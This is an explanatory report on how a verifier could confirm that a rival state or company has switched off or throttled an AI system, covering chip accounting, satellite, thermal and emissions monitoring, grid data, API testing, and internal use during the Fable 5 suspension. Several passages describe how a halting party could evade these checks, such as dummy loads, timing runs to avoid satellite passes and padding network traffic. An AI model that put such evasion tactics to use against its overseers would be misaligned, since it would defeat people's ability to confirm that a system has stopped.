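# Verifying that a rival has switched off or throttled its AI systems

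## What exactly would a rival have to prove?

Verifying an AI shutdown means checking whether a state or company that claims to have switched off or slowed down an AI system has done so. A government might offer to stop a system it considers dangerous if a rival government stops its own. Each side wants evidence that the other has stopped, because whoever stops alone may give up an advantage for nothing. The party that makes the claim is the halting party. The party that checks it is the verifier, which may be the rival itself, an international body or a third party that both sides accept.

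Researchers have borrowed much of their thinking on this from arms control, and most of them began by asking how to check limits on the training of new AI models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, from satellite images to automatic reports by chips, and sorts them by how much cooperation each one needs. Some of these methods can also be used on a system that is already in service, but others fit it badly because of the way such a system runs.

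### How a deployed system runs

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of data and adjust those numbers step by step. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

To put a model into service, an operator copies the weights into the memory of a group of specialised AI chips (the largest models do not fit on one). The group receives requests and returns answers over a network. Each group can handle a limited number of requests at a time, so the operator loads the same weights onto more groups, in several data centers and often in several countries. Many developers rent part of this capacity from cloud companies, sometimes from competing ones, and those companies may sell access to the model to their own customers. The developer's staff also use the model for their own work,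 which is called internal deployment.

Shutting down a group of chips stops only the copy of the model running on them, so there is no single machine to switch off. Nor does a shutdown erase the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which can fit on a single commercial disk.

### What the halting party might be claiming

"We have switched it off" can mean at least five things, and a different fact would make each of them false.

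| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| All of the halting party's AI chips are off | Any chip under its control, at a known site or a hidden one, is computing |
| A named model runs nowhere | One copy, anywhere, produces an output for anyone |
| The public service is closed | An outside customer still gets answers from the model, directly or through a reseller |
| Use stays below a cap | The total across all sites, known and hidden, exceeds the cap |
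| An older model has replaced a newer one | The newer model still answers requests that the older one should handle |

The claim that all chips are off is the bluntest and, in one respect, the easiest to check, because the verifier only needs to know whether a chip is computing, not what it is computing. But shutting down every chip would be extremely expensive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions verifiably powering down or destroying chips in one footnote and sets the option aside because it would do so much damage to a state's AI industry. A rival should therefore probably expect narrower claims.

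When a halt covers only one named model, the chips stay on and run other things. Harack and colleagues point out that general-purpose hardware can do many different computations, so an observer can learn little about what a data center is doing from its size and the type of chip inside. The agreement also has to cover the model's descendants, because one more day of training would change the weights, and an agreement that names only one exact set of weights would permit that near-copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights can show whether two models are identical, but showing that one is a slightly altered descendant of the other takes a tamper-resistant record of every change. A verifier checking for descendants therefore needs that record.

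A promise to close the public service is much smaller, because the developer could keep it while moving the same chips to internal work. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that checks on public products would miss disinformation operations, cyber attacks and unsafe research conducted out of public view.

Throttling an AI system means reducing how much it runs, how fast it runs or what it may do, without stopping it. A cap is one form of throttling, and it needs a unit before anyone can check it. A limit on requests does not limit computation, because current models can use far more computation on one answer than on another. Harack and colleagues therefore list several quantities an operator could declare, including the computing budget, the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and the memory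 used.

A rival that announces a rollback, the replacement of a newer model with an older one, is claiming both that the older model now serves the public and that the newer one is no longer in use. The scope of the second claim depends on its wording. If it covers only the public service, the rival can keep the newer model for its own staff and still be telling the truth.

### Why "nowhere" is harder to show than "not here"

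If a rival claims that the chips in one hall are off, an inspector can check every machine there. The claim that no copy of a system is running anywhere can't be checked this way, because it isn't limited to known sites. An inspector who finds nothing at ninety-nine sites still can't rule out a copy running at a hundredth that nobody disclosed.

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove it lacks one, it must supply a great deal of evidence of different kinds and may still fail to convince. Model weights make the asymmetry worse because copying them leaves the original unchanged.

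Verifiers can partly get around this problem. They usually begin with the halting party's declarations, which replace an endless search with a list of specific statements to check, and they also look for omissions. They can also use the fact that chips, unlike files, exist in limited numbers. If the halting party owns T chips and the verifier has accounted for A of them, at most T − A are hidden. This limits how many chips could be hidden but doesn't prove that none are, and the limit is only as accurate as the estimate of T. In a hypothetical case, the verifier has accounted for 940,000 chips and believes the halting party owns between 950,000 and 1,050,000. Between 10,000 and 110,000 chips are then unaccounted for, and inspecting the known sites more carefully will not narrow that range. Secret chip production would widen it, although Harack and colleagues note that a country's money and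 skilled people are also limited.

The other approach is to control the weights. Scher and Thiergart say any rule about inference depends on the verifier knowing of every running copy and on the agreed oversight applying to each. They think the verifier can know of every copy if security is strict enough to keep the weights inside a particular data center, which the verifier then watches closely. They also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them and, more speculatively, running one essential part of the computation at a single monitored site. Both ideas depend on security that may not hold against a state.

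All of this has to be in place early. A camera installed on the day of the halt only covers disks that leave the building afterwards, so it cannot rule out that one left the year before. If the halting party has handled a model under ordinary commercial security, it may be impossible to prove that no copy runs anywhere, however cooperative that party now becomes.

### Models whose weights are already public

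Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Such a developer can close its own service and take down the download page, but it cannot control the copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model. The developer therefore cannot ensure that the model runs nowhere, let alone prove it. The same is true of stolen weights.

A government can do somewhat more than a developer. It could forbid the model on its territory and check which models monitored chips load. Harack and colleagues discuss a scheme in which such chips identify each model by a fingerprint and block unknown ones. They doubt that blocking every unknown model would be practical or even desirable when open models are so widely used, and they say explicitly that the scheme would prove nothing about chips outside it. A halting party can therefore honestly claim,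 at most, that its own chips do not run a given open-weight model. That may do little to reassure a rival if third countries, or the rival's own companies, are running the same model.

### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest breakdown of the verifier's task. It is based on the distinction between declared compute, meaning the chips and uses that the halting party has disclosed, and undeclared compute, meaning those it has not. Their framework covers both development and deployment. One possible rule it includes is a halt, under which a party refrains from further development or large-scale deployment of a model while the model poses unmanageable security risks. The framework's four subgoals are listed below, with how each applies to a halt.

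- Subgoal 1.A: the declared uses are accurate. If the halting party reports that a cluster of chips spent last week running an older model, the verifier establishes that it did.
- Subgoal 1.B: the declared uses comply with the rule. Taking the report as accurate, the verifier establishes that the older model is not the halted one under another name, or that the reported use stays under the cap.
- Subgoal 2.A: the declared chips have no undeclared uses. The verifier adds up the hours for which each chip was available and looks for time that no declared work explains.
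- Subgoal 2.B: there are no undeclared clusters, whether in a hidden building or in an unreported corner of a known data center.

What a rival has to prove depends on what it claims. If it claims to have switched everything off, there are no declared uses to examine, so 1.A and 1.B barely apply and the proof mainly concerns idle chips (2.A) and hidden ones (2.B). A halt on one named model requires all four, so the promise that is politically easier to make is harder to check. The scheme is excessive for the closure of a public service, because a would-be customer can test most of that claim.

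Baker and colleagues judge a whole regime by its weakest subgoal, because a violator will violate whichever one carries the lowest chance of detection. They add that small violations of several subgoals could combine into a large one. During a halt, for example, if the verifier's accounts for 100,000 declared chips carry a 5 percent margin of error, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected even without a secret data center.

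The framework also covers only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, which limits its use for verifying a halt. Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model could be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. They think two of the six verification approaches they examine might detect smaller deployments: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Power meters would probably miss a small deployment because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers and interviews are also weak here, because so few people need to know about a small deployment. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared, and much of the equipment it describes did not yet exist.

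### Why a halt is different from a limit on training

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware at once. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. A violator could split the run among twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide any one of them. But the run would need all twenty sites, and each one adds to the chance of exposure.

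A state could run forbidden inference on just 5,000 chips. If each copy of the model took sixteen chips (a figure assumed for illustration), they would hold about 310 copies, each able to work on many requests at once. That might be plenty for a state that wants a few hundred copies looking for weaknesses in a rival's software, though it is far too little for a popular public service.

Training and inference also differ in how chips communicate. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates to its weights, whereas a group of chips doing inference takes in and sends out text. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still run inference but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. This method is promising for verifying a limit on training but useless for verifying a halt, because it allows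 inference to continue.

A short violation is also harder to catch than a long one. Frontier training usually takes months, which gives a verifier many chances to notice it, but a rival could run a halted model for an afternoon and then stop it again. If a fraction f of all recorded work is forbidden and the verifier examines n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one forbidden piece is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 300 checks, the verifier would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation that makes up 1 percent of the work, but only about a 3 percent chance if it makes up a hundredth of a percent. Both figures assume that the work is in the records and that the verifier recognises any violation it examines.

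Harack and colleagues consider deployment generally harder to govern than development, partly because even modest use of a model in violation of the rules might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. They also worry that rules on use force the verifier to look at private or secret requests, and that the same request can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. These two concerns apply less to a complete halt, because the content of a request doesn't matter when nobody may run the model, but they return if the halt allows exemptions.

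Training and inference have become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an Alignment Forum post based on about a week's work, describes a developer that uses 95 percent of its chips, all under inspection, to generate attempts, and the other 5 percent, in covert data centers, to calculate the updates. A halt on all inference would stop most of those attempts. If the halt allowed the developer to keep running the model internally, perhaps for safety tests, it could still generate attempts for training, and the verifier would have to find out what happens to the outputs.

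## Can satellites and power-grid data show that a known data center has gone idle?

A verifier that knows where a data center is can watch it without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph the site and measure how warm it is, and the verifier may be able to find out how much electricity it uses. This evidence can show whether the chips are calculating much, but not what they are calculating.

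### From computation to heat

An AI chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Fans or pumped liquid carry the heat to cooling units on the roof or in the yard, where more fans release it into the air. The cooling units need electricity too. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the facility's total power use divided by the power use of its computing equipment. *Methodology*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, uses a default PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. At those values, a site whose computers draw 50 megawatts would use 60 to 70 megawatts in total.

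A site that takes in almost no power from any source is doing almost no computing, whatever software the operator has installed. But a site that takes in 100 megawatts isn't necessarily running the halted model. It could be running an older model or another customer's model, or mining bitcoin.

### Ordinary satellite images

Optical satellites take photographs from above. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst explains how to recognise data halls, substations, generators and cooling towers in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The small fans on some cooling units only become distinct below about 30 centimetres per pixel.

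Epoch AI uses such images to estimate how much power a site can handle. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure them. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and from that how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit document implies about 212 megawatts.

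The estimates are not always that close. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Its researchers also tuned the model on the reference data, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI reckons that 80 percent of its estimates of how much power a data center's computers draw fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so computers that draw 100 megawatts might appear to draw between about 71 and 140. The researchers can also misidentify equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

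The bigger problem for verifying a halt is that all these numbers describe capacity. The estimate counts fans whether or not they are running, so it would be the same the day before a shutdown and the day after.

Signs of actual use are subtler. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour and leaves a coloured smear. Researchers at Epoch AI look for these smears, for condensed water vapour above cooling towers and for parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how they tracked a site in Inner Mongolia, China. In June 2025 they classified Building 1, with an estimated 42 megawatts of computing equipment, as operational because it was structurally complete and some of its fans showed smears. In March 2026, vapour above some of the towers suggested it was still running. Building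 4 had cooling towers by then but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. They revised that judgment in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

This required no cooperation from anyone at Horinger, which is encouraging for a verifier. But the smears of June 2025 and the vapour of March 2026 are nine months apart, and Building 1 could have been off for most of that time without the images showing it. A government checking a halt would order images far more often.

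Epoch AI uses these signs to infer when a building opened, whereas a verifier would be using them to infer that one had gone idle. Even to date an opening, Epoch AI wants several signs together. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes moving fans on many cooling units, along with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were in use. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a small number of fans show smears, but the estimate of computing power stays at zero because construction was still going on. Fans can evidently turn before the computers start work, perhaps because someone is testing them.

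Fans can also stand still while computers are working. An operator with spare cooling may leave some of them off on a cold day, and vapour is hard to see in warm, dry air. Motionless fans in one image are therefore weak evidence that a site is idle. Repeated images showing every fan motionless through a hot month would be much stronger evidence, provided that the site uses cooling equipment a satellite can see. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

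The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical than Epoch AI about this kind of evidence. It considers optical images better for tracking construction than for tracking a finished site, and says that parked cars show only that staff are probably present. It adds that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast their fans are turning. The smears do seem to distinguish moving fans from still ones, but this only helps a verifier judge whether a site is on or off, not whether it has cut its use by half.

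### Thermal images

Thermal sensors detect the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. They provide more direct evidence of whether a data center is running, because a cooling unit soon returns to the temperature of its surroundings after it shuts off.

Much depends on the resolution of the thermal images. Landsat, a long-running public satellite programme, measures surface temperature once every 16 days with pixels 100 metres across, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates heat in cities. At that resolution, a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would fill about ten pixels, based on the 100,000-square-metre footprint given by the Federation of American Scientists. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres across. These would divide the same footprint into about 8,000 pixels, enough to tell one bank of cooling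 units from another. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which is enough to cover a site whose location the verifier already knows.

If the Ajman site used its full 100 megawatts, it would give off an average of roughly 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunshine delivers. At 1 megawatt, the average would be roughly 10 watts. A thermal camera should easily detect that difference, especially at night, when the sun isn't warming the roofs, but telling 1 megawatt from 3 would probably be very hard. Much of the heat also leaves as warm air or vapour, which the camera detects less well than the metal it came from.

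The best-known published image of this kind shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, rather than an AI site. SatVu (2025) released the thermal picture and said it made clear which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. The company called the activity "near-real-time". But the space news outlet Payload reported that the HotSat-1 satellite took the picture before its camera failed, and the satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*, so the picture was about two years old when SatVu published it. It does suggest that a satellite can distinguish working equipment from idle equipment, though SatVu didn't publish a comparison with the site's power records.

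SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite detected heat at a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced that the plant had produced its first fuel from domestic crude. It also reports that a night image showed an Australian gas-export plant running at 50 percent of capacity. If a satellite could measure a data center's load that way, a verifier could use it to check a cap as well as a complete shutdown. But SatVu gave no margin of error for the 50 percent figure and didn't explain how it got it. The company also had an interest in making the technique look good.

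Drones can get closer to a data center than satellites can. SynMax, which sells monitoring of industrial sites, flew a thermal camera over the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe built for OpenAI. It found raised temperatures across all the cooling equipment of the first two units, which it rated at 120 megawatts each, and concluded that both were fully operational. In July 2026 SynMax did the same at a data hall in Muskogee, where the heat exchangers were warm to hot along the whole block. Both are real AI sites, but they are in a country where SynMax could fly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a state can close its airspace to aircraft and drones, whereas satellites need no permission.

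Warm land around a data center is not good evidence that the data center is running. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to study land temperatures around AI data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that the study, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, covered more than 6,000 sites between 2004 and 2024 and found average warming of about 2°C, with up to 9°C in some cases. But building a data center also replaces fields with roofs and asphalt, which get hot in the sun whether or not the chips are running, so some of that warmth would probably remain after a shutdown. A verifier would do better to compare the temperature of the cooling units with that of the rest of the site on the same night.

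Satellites can also miss a short run. If a satellite passes over once every 16 days and the operator runs the chips for one day chosen at random, the satellite has about a 6 percent chance of passing that day. Orbits are predictable, so the operator can instead choose a day with no pass. More satellites would help, but clouds block both thermal and ordinary images, and a violator can wait for a cloudy week. Wasil and colleagues also mention hiding the waste heat by pumping it into a large body of water, which is slower and more expensive.

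### Sites that generate their own electricity

Some of the largest AI data centers run on gas turbines on or near the site. Electricity from these turbines may never pass through the public grid, so the grid operator's records can show almost no electricity use while the chips run at full power.

The gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, one of which satellites can detect by how it absorbs sunlight. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) looked for these emissions over the power plant of Colossus 2, a data center near Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), whose computers need nearly a gigawatt of power. The researchers used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. A single scan is too noisy to show the plume from one plant, so they rotated the scans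 to align the wind direction, averaged two weeks of scans at a time and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines were installed. To calibrate the method, they applied it to seven American power plants that measure their own emissions. The raw estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they corrected the Colossus 2 figures accordingly.

The plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kilograms an hour. Emissions lagged behind the growth in the number of turbines, which indicated that some turbines were not yet running. So, unlike a count of cooling towers, the method gives some information about use as well as capacity.

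Detection worked partly because the turbines polluted so heavily. Most of them lacked equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and emissions were about 19 times the level expected from the permanent plant's permit. Gauld and colleagues say that their analysis could not detect emissions at the expected level. A smaller site would also go undetected. They estimate that the uncontrolled turbines emitted 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, so 100 megawatts from such turbines would produce about 93 kilograms an hour, less than half the error on a single two-week estimate. The absence of a plume therefore would not show whether a 100-megawatt site had stopped.

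TEMPO doesn't cover China or Russia. Gauld and colleagues suggest that satellites in lower orbits, which cover the whole world, could support a similar analysis. Those satellites typically pass about once a day, which gives far fewer measurements to average, so a verifier might need more than two weeks to confirm that a large gas-powered site had gone idle. Thermal images would probably be quicker, since they can show which exhaust stacks are hot.

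### What the grid can reveal, and to whom

For a site on the public grid, electricity meter readings are the most direct evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an analyst searches utility records for a high load that barely changes between day and night. Smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines can show much the same pattern, which makes it hard to find an unknown data center from power records alone. This matters less for a known site because the verifier knows whose meter it is, but getting the readings is difficult.

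The operator has the site's power data, as do the utility and, for a large site, usually the company that runs the transmission grid. In a rival state, all three may take orders from the government whose claim the verifier wants to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore class power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues mention that a state can instead steal the grid data or place its own measuring devices on the grid. Both are intelligence operations in a rival's territory, and a rival that discovered the spying might supply false readings. A meter would avoid much of this if both sides agreed to it.

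Countries also differ in how much they disclose about a site's power supply. In May 2025 the public utility in Memphis announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at the first Colossus site, 8 through an existing substation and 142 through a new one, and that it expected to supply another 150 in the autumn. A foreign government could read that announcement for free, but it covered only what the utility supplied or planned to supply, so an outsider couldn't use it to track the site's daily consumption. American officials who wanted the same information about a site in a more secretive country might have to rely on satellites and spies. A private company checking a competitor is worse off than either government, since it can buy satellite images but can't legally obtain another customer's meter readings without permission.

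When a large load such as a data center suddenly drops off an alternating-current grid, supply briefly exceeds demand, so the generators speed up slightly and the grid's frequency rises. A sensor in an ordinary wall socket anywhere on the same grid can record this without the data center operator's consent. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load in Virginia dropped at once, an event later reviewed by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. On a hypothetical grid whose frequency moves by 0.1 hertz for every 2,500 megawatts of imbalance, a loss of that size would raise the frequency by 0.06 hertz. Losing a 100-megawatt site would raise it by 0.004 hertz, which would probably be too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

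Even a clear jump would not show where the load had been, and an operator could avoid causing one by shutting the site down over several hours, which would give the grid's generators time to adjust. A drop in load also does not mean that the chips have stopped, because a site with enough backup power can disconnect from the grid and keep computing. Most data centers have diesel generators for emergencies. Epoch AI says that operators often size them to carry the whole site at its peak, although some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power.

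A data center can't secretly replace grid power with diesel generators for long. If the generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site needs 600,000 litres a day, or twenty tankers of 30,000 litres each. The exhausts would be hot and the tankers would be hard to hide. A verifier with grid data should therefore check thermal images of the generators before accepting a fall in consumption as a shutdown.

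Power-quality sensors provide more detail. They record the exact shape of the voltage and current waveforms, which the power supplies of computers and other electronics distort in characteristic ways. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities*, a 2026 review of how large data centers affect the grid, recommends that engineers at some sites record these waveforms, their distortion and the state of the backup power supply. Someone with all those records could probably distinguish a site that had stopped from one that had switched to its generators. But the recommendation is about grid reliability, and most of the measurements would have to come from the site or its substation. The idea that a rival could recognise an idle data center from distortion a few kilometres down the line is, for now, speculation, and the review identifies a shortage of field measurements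 from real data centers as the main gap in the subject.

### A 100-megawatt site in four states

A hypothetical site uses 100 megawatts when all its chips are working. At a PUE of 1.2, about 83 megawatts go to the computers and 17 to cooling and other overhead. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the site has about 100,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that a chip that is on but idle accounts for a fifth of the power of a busy one, that overhead shrinks in proportion to the computing, and that a site with every chip off still uses 1 megawatt for lights, pumps and security. These values are illustrative, not measured.

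| State of the site | Power used | What else could explain the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 100 MW | Any model, training run or other customer's work that keeps all the chips busy |
| Half the usual work | 50 to 60 MW | The halted model on half the chips, with everything else gone |
| Idle, chips switched on | 20 MW | 20,000 chips working at full power and 80,000 switched off |
| Off | 1 MW | Up to 1,000 chips working, if almost nothing else on the site draws power |

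There are two figures for half load because the operator can arrange the work in different ways. Switching off half the chips halves the power to 50 megawatts. If all the chips stay on and each does half as much work, the site also draws power while they idle, and the total is 60 megawatts. That 10-megawatt difference is a problem for anyone checking a cap on computation, because it is enough to run 10,000 busy chips.

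An idle site with its machines still on is the case most likely to mislead a verifier, because the power it draws could also run a working model. An honest operator might stop all work, leave the machines on and point to the fall from 100 megawatts to 20 as evidence. But 20 megawatts could also run 20,000 chips at full power, enough for 1,250 copies of the halted model at the earlier illustrative figure of sixteen chips per copy. The problem remains whatever share of full power idle chips draw, because the operator could switch off some of the chips and use the same power to run the rest.

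Turning the chips off removes most of this ambiguity. One megawatt would still support about 60 copies at the same sixteen chips each, but that is a twentieth of the possible violation at the idle site. Where other checks leave doubt about what the chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten also fall back on powering the hardware down and continuously verifying that it stays off. A party that wants outsiders to believe it has halted should cut the power, even if idling would be more convenient.

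Some of the four states are also harder to tell apart than others. With a good thermal image, a verifier could probably distinguish full load from off, and perhaps from idle, but would have trouble distinguishing 50 megawatts from 60. A utility meter would easily show that difference, but not what the 50 megawatts were used for.

### Reasons for a busy site to stay busy

The most innocent reason a data center might stay busy after a halt is that it has other customers. Epoch AI says it often doesn't know who uses a data center or how much of it, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are frequently secret. If a developer keeps its promise and stops running a model, the cloud company will want to rent the same chips to someone else, and power consumption could return to its old level within days. The verifier would then be able to tell an honest halt from a false one only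 by a temporary change in power consumption.

The operator can also keep consumption up with a dummy load, such as pointless calculations on the chips or a bank of the electric heaters engineers use to test generators. Suppose an agreement allows the 100-megawatt site to run at 60. The operator switches off 40,000 chips, then turns on 20 megawatts of heaters so that the verifier gets used to a reading of 80 and to the explanation that the heaters are being tested. If the operator later replaces the heaters with 20,000 working chips, the meter will still read 80. A thermal satellite would not reveal the change either, unless it could show where on the site the heat was coming from.

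A dummy load can only raise a site's power reading, so an operator can't use one to make a working site look switched off. A verifier should therefore be suspicious of any load that continues during a halt, even if the operator has a plausible explanation for it. The verifier could refuse to count a site as stopped until its power consumption from all sources falls close to zero.

The remaining possibility is to look at how power use varies over time. Demand for a public chatbot should rise and fall with its users' waking hours, whereas a training run might keep its chips busy all night and pause them together when they exchange updates. An analyst with second-by-second readings might be able to tell the two apart if the operator weren't trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a state's workloads from measures such as power consumption, because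 the state could add dummy calculations or schedule its work to imitate something permitted. They think it would be easier if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because it could then record the power profiles of workloads it had correctly identified and compare later readings with those profiles. Telling apart two models of similar size is much harder than telling training from serving, because the two models could produce nearly identical power readings when serving the same users on the same chips.

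## If the public service closes, has the system stopped?

A verifier can't tell from electricity readings which model a data center is running. If the public can use the model, though, a much simpler test is to become a customer and ask it something. A rival can do this cheaply and without permission. This is a good way to check that a public service has closed, but it reveals very little about what the developer's own staff are doing with the model.

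### What a customer can find out

Most business customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's program sends some text and the name of a model. A gateway, which is a server between the customer and the AI chips, checks the account and passes the request to a group of chips that holds the model's weights. The developer can close the service just by making the gateway return an error for that model's name. The chips behind it can keep running.

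On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic cut off public access to Claude Fable 5, a model it had released three days earlier. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that the programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful answer before his requests began to return a 404 ("not found") error. Vercel, which offers many companies' models through a gateway, announced that it had suspended Fable 5 for all users. Neither is part of Anthropic, so a rival had independent evidence of the closure almost at once.

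One genuine answer from the model disproves the claim that the service has closed, but an error shows only that the gateway refused one customer. A developer could refuse customers in a rival's country and keep serving its own. The order that led to the Fable 5 suspension asked for something similar. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government told the company to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it could have checked, a tester in Paris would have received errors while Americans kept using the service.

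A careful verifier would therefore test from several countries, including the halting party's own, with accounts that the developer can't trace back to it. It would also have to try every company that resells the model. For Fable 5 that meant at least Amazon, Google and Microsoft. (Working out which model is really behind an answer is a separate problem.)

Developers usually also report outages on a status page, but they write the page themselves, so it is just another statement by the halting party.

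### Traffic measured by other companies

Some online marketplaces for AI models, such as OpenRouter, publish how many tokens each model handles. If a model's count falls to zero, the marketplace's customers are no longer getting answers under that name, which a verifier could also learn by sending one request. The counts might be more useful for checking whether use has fallen by half. But they cover only requests made through that marketplace, and many large customers buy directly from the developer.

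Network companies such as Cloudflare estimate the popularity of internet services from the traffic they handle. These estimates could help confirm that a whole chatbot had closed, but they are much less useful when a developer withdraws only one of several models. All Things How reported that every other Claude model kept working during the suspension. Customers who switched from Fable 5 to another Claude model would still have sent traffic to the same company, so that company's total traffic might hardly have changed.

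Someone who can watch the cable can learn more, even if the traffic is encrypted. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services send the answer to the user as it is produced. Encryption hides the words in each packet but usually not the packet's size or timing. A long answer therefore shows up as a stream of small packets whose sizes and spacing follow the model's output. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that these patterns can reveal the topic of a user's request, even when a service groups tokens.

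An eavesdropper that can infer a conversation's topic should also be able to recognise that a language model is answering. This is an extrapolation, because *Whisper Leak* deals with conversations that the eavesdropper already knows are with a language model. Finding an undeclared service among a data center's other outgoing traffic would be harder. The eavesdropper also needs access to the right cable, which in a rival state probably means an intelligence operation. An operator that wants to hide the service can pad its packets to a uniform size or send each answer only once it is complete.

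Measuring the volume of traffic doesn't help much either, because text takes up so little space. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips run about 310 copies of a model. If each copy produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its requests, and each token takes four bytes, the copies together produce about 10 megabits a second, which an ordinary home broadband connection could carry. Sending every token in its own packet would multiply that figure, but the output could still go unnoticed in a large data center's normal traffic. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) may send out even less, since it can work on files inside the data center and report only the result.

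### What closure leaves running

Staff can send requests to the same weights by an internal route that bypasses the public gateway. A developer can close the public service and leave that route open.

The Fable 5 suspension probably left some internal use in place. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records Anthropic's announcement that it had disabled access for all customers, a term that does not include employees. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that the government's order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that its American employees could keep using the models.

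Anthropic also spent those weeks improving the safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs, and found that it blocked the technique that had alarmed the government in over 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether Fable 5 was running during these tests, but testing the safeguards properly would be difficult without running the model.

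A few customers also regained access to the underlying model before the public did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was only ever available to a small group of trusted organisations. After the government approved this on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The export controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. So for up to five days, selected customers could use the model while the public could not, and more thorough testing of the public service would not have revealed this.

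When a developer closes its public service, how much keeps running depends on how much the developer uses its own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's research organisation in mid-August 2026, AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a human worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If both dollar figures describe the same group of people, the average must be at least $940 a day, or close to $1 million a day for every thousand researchers. OpenAI took these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

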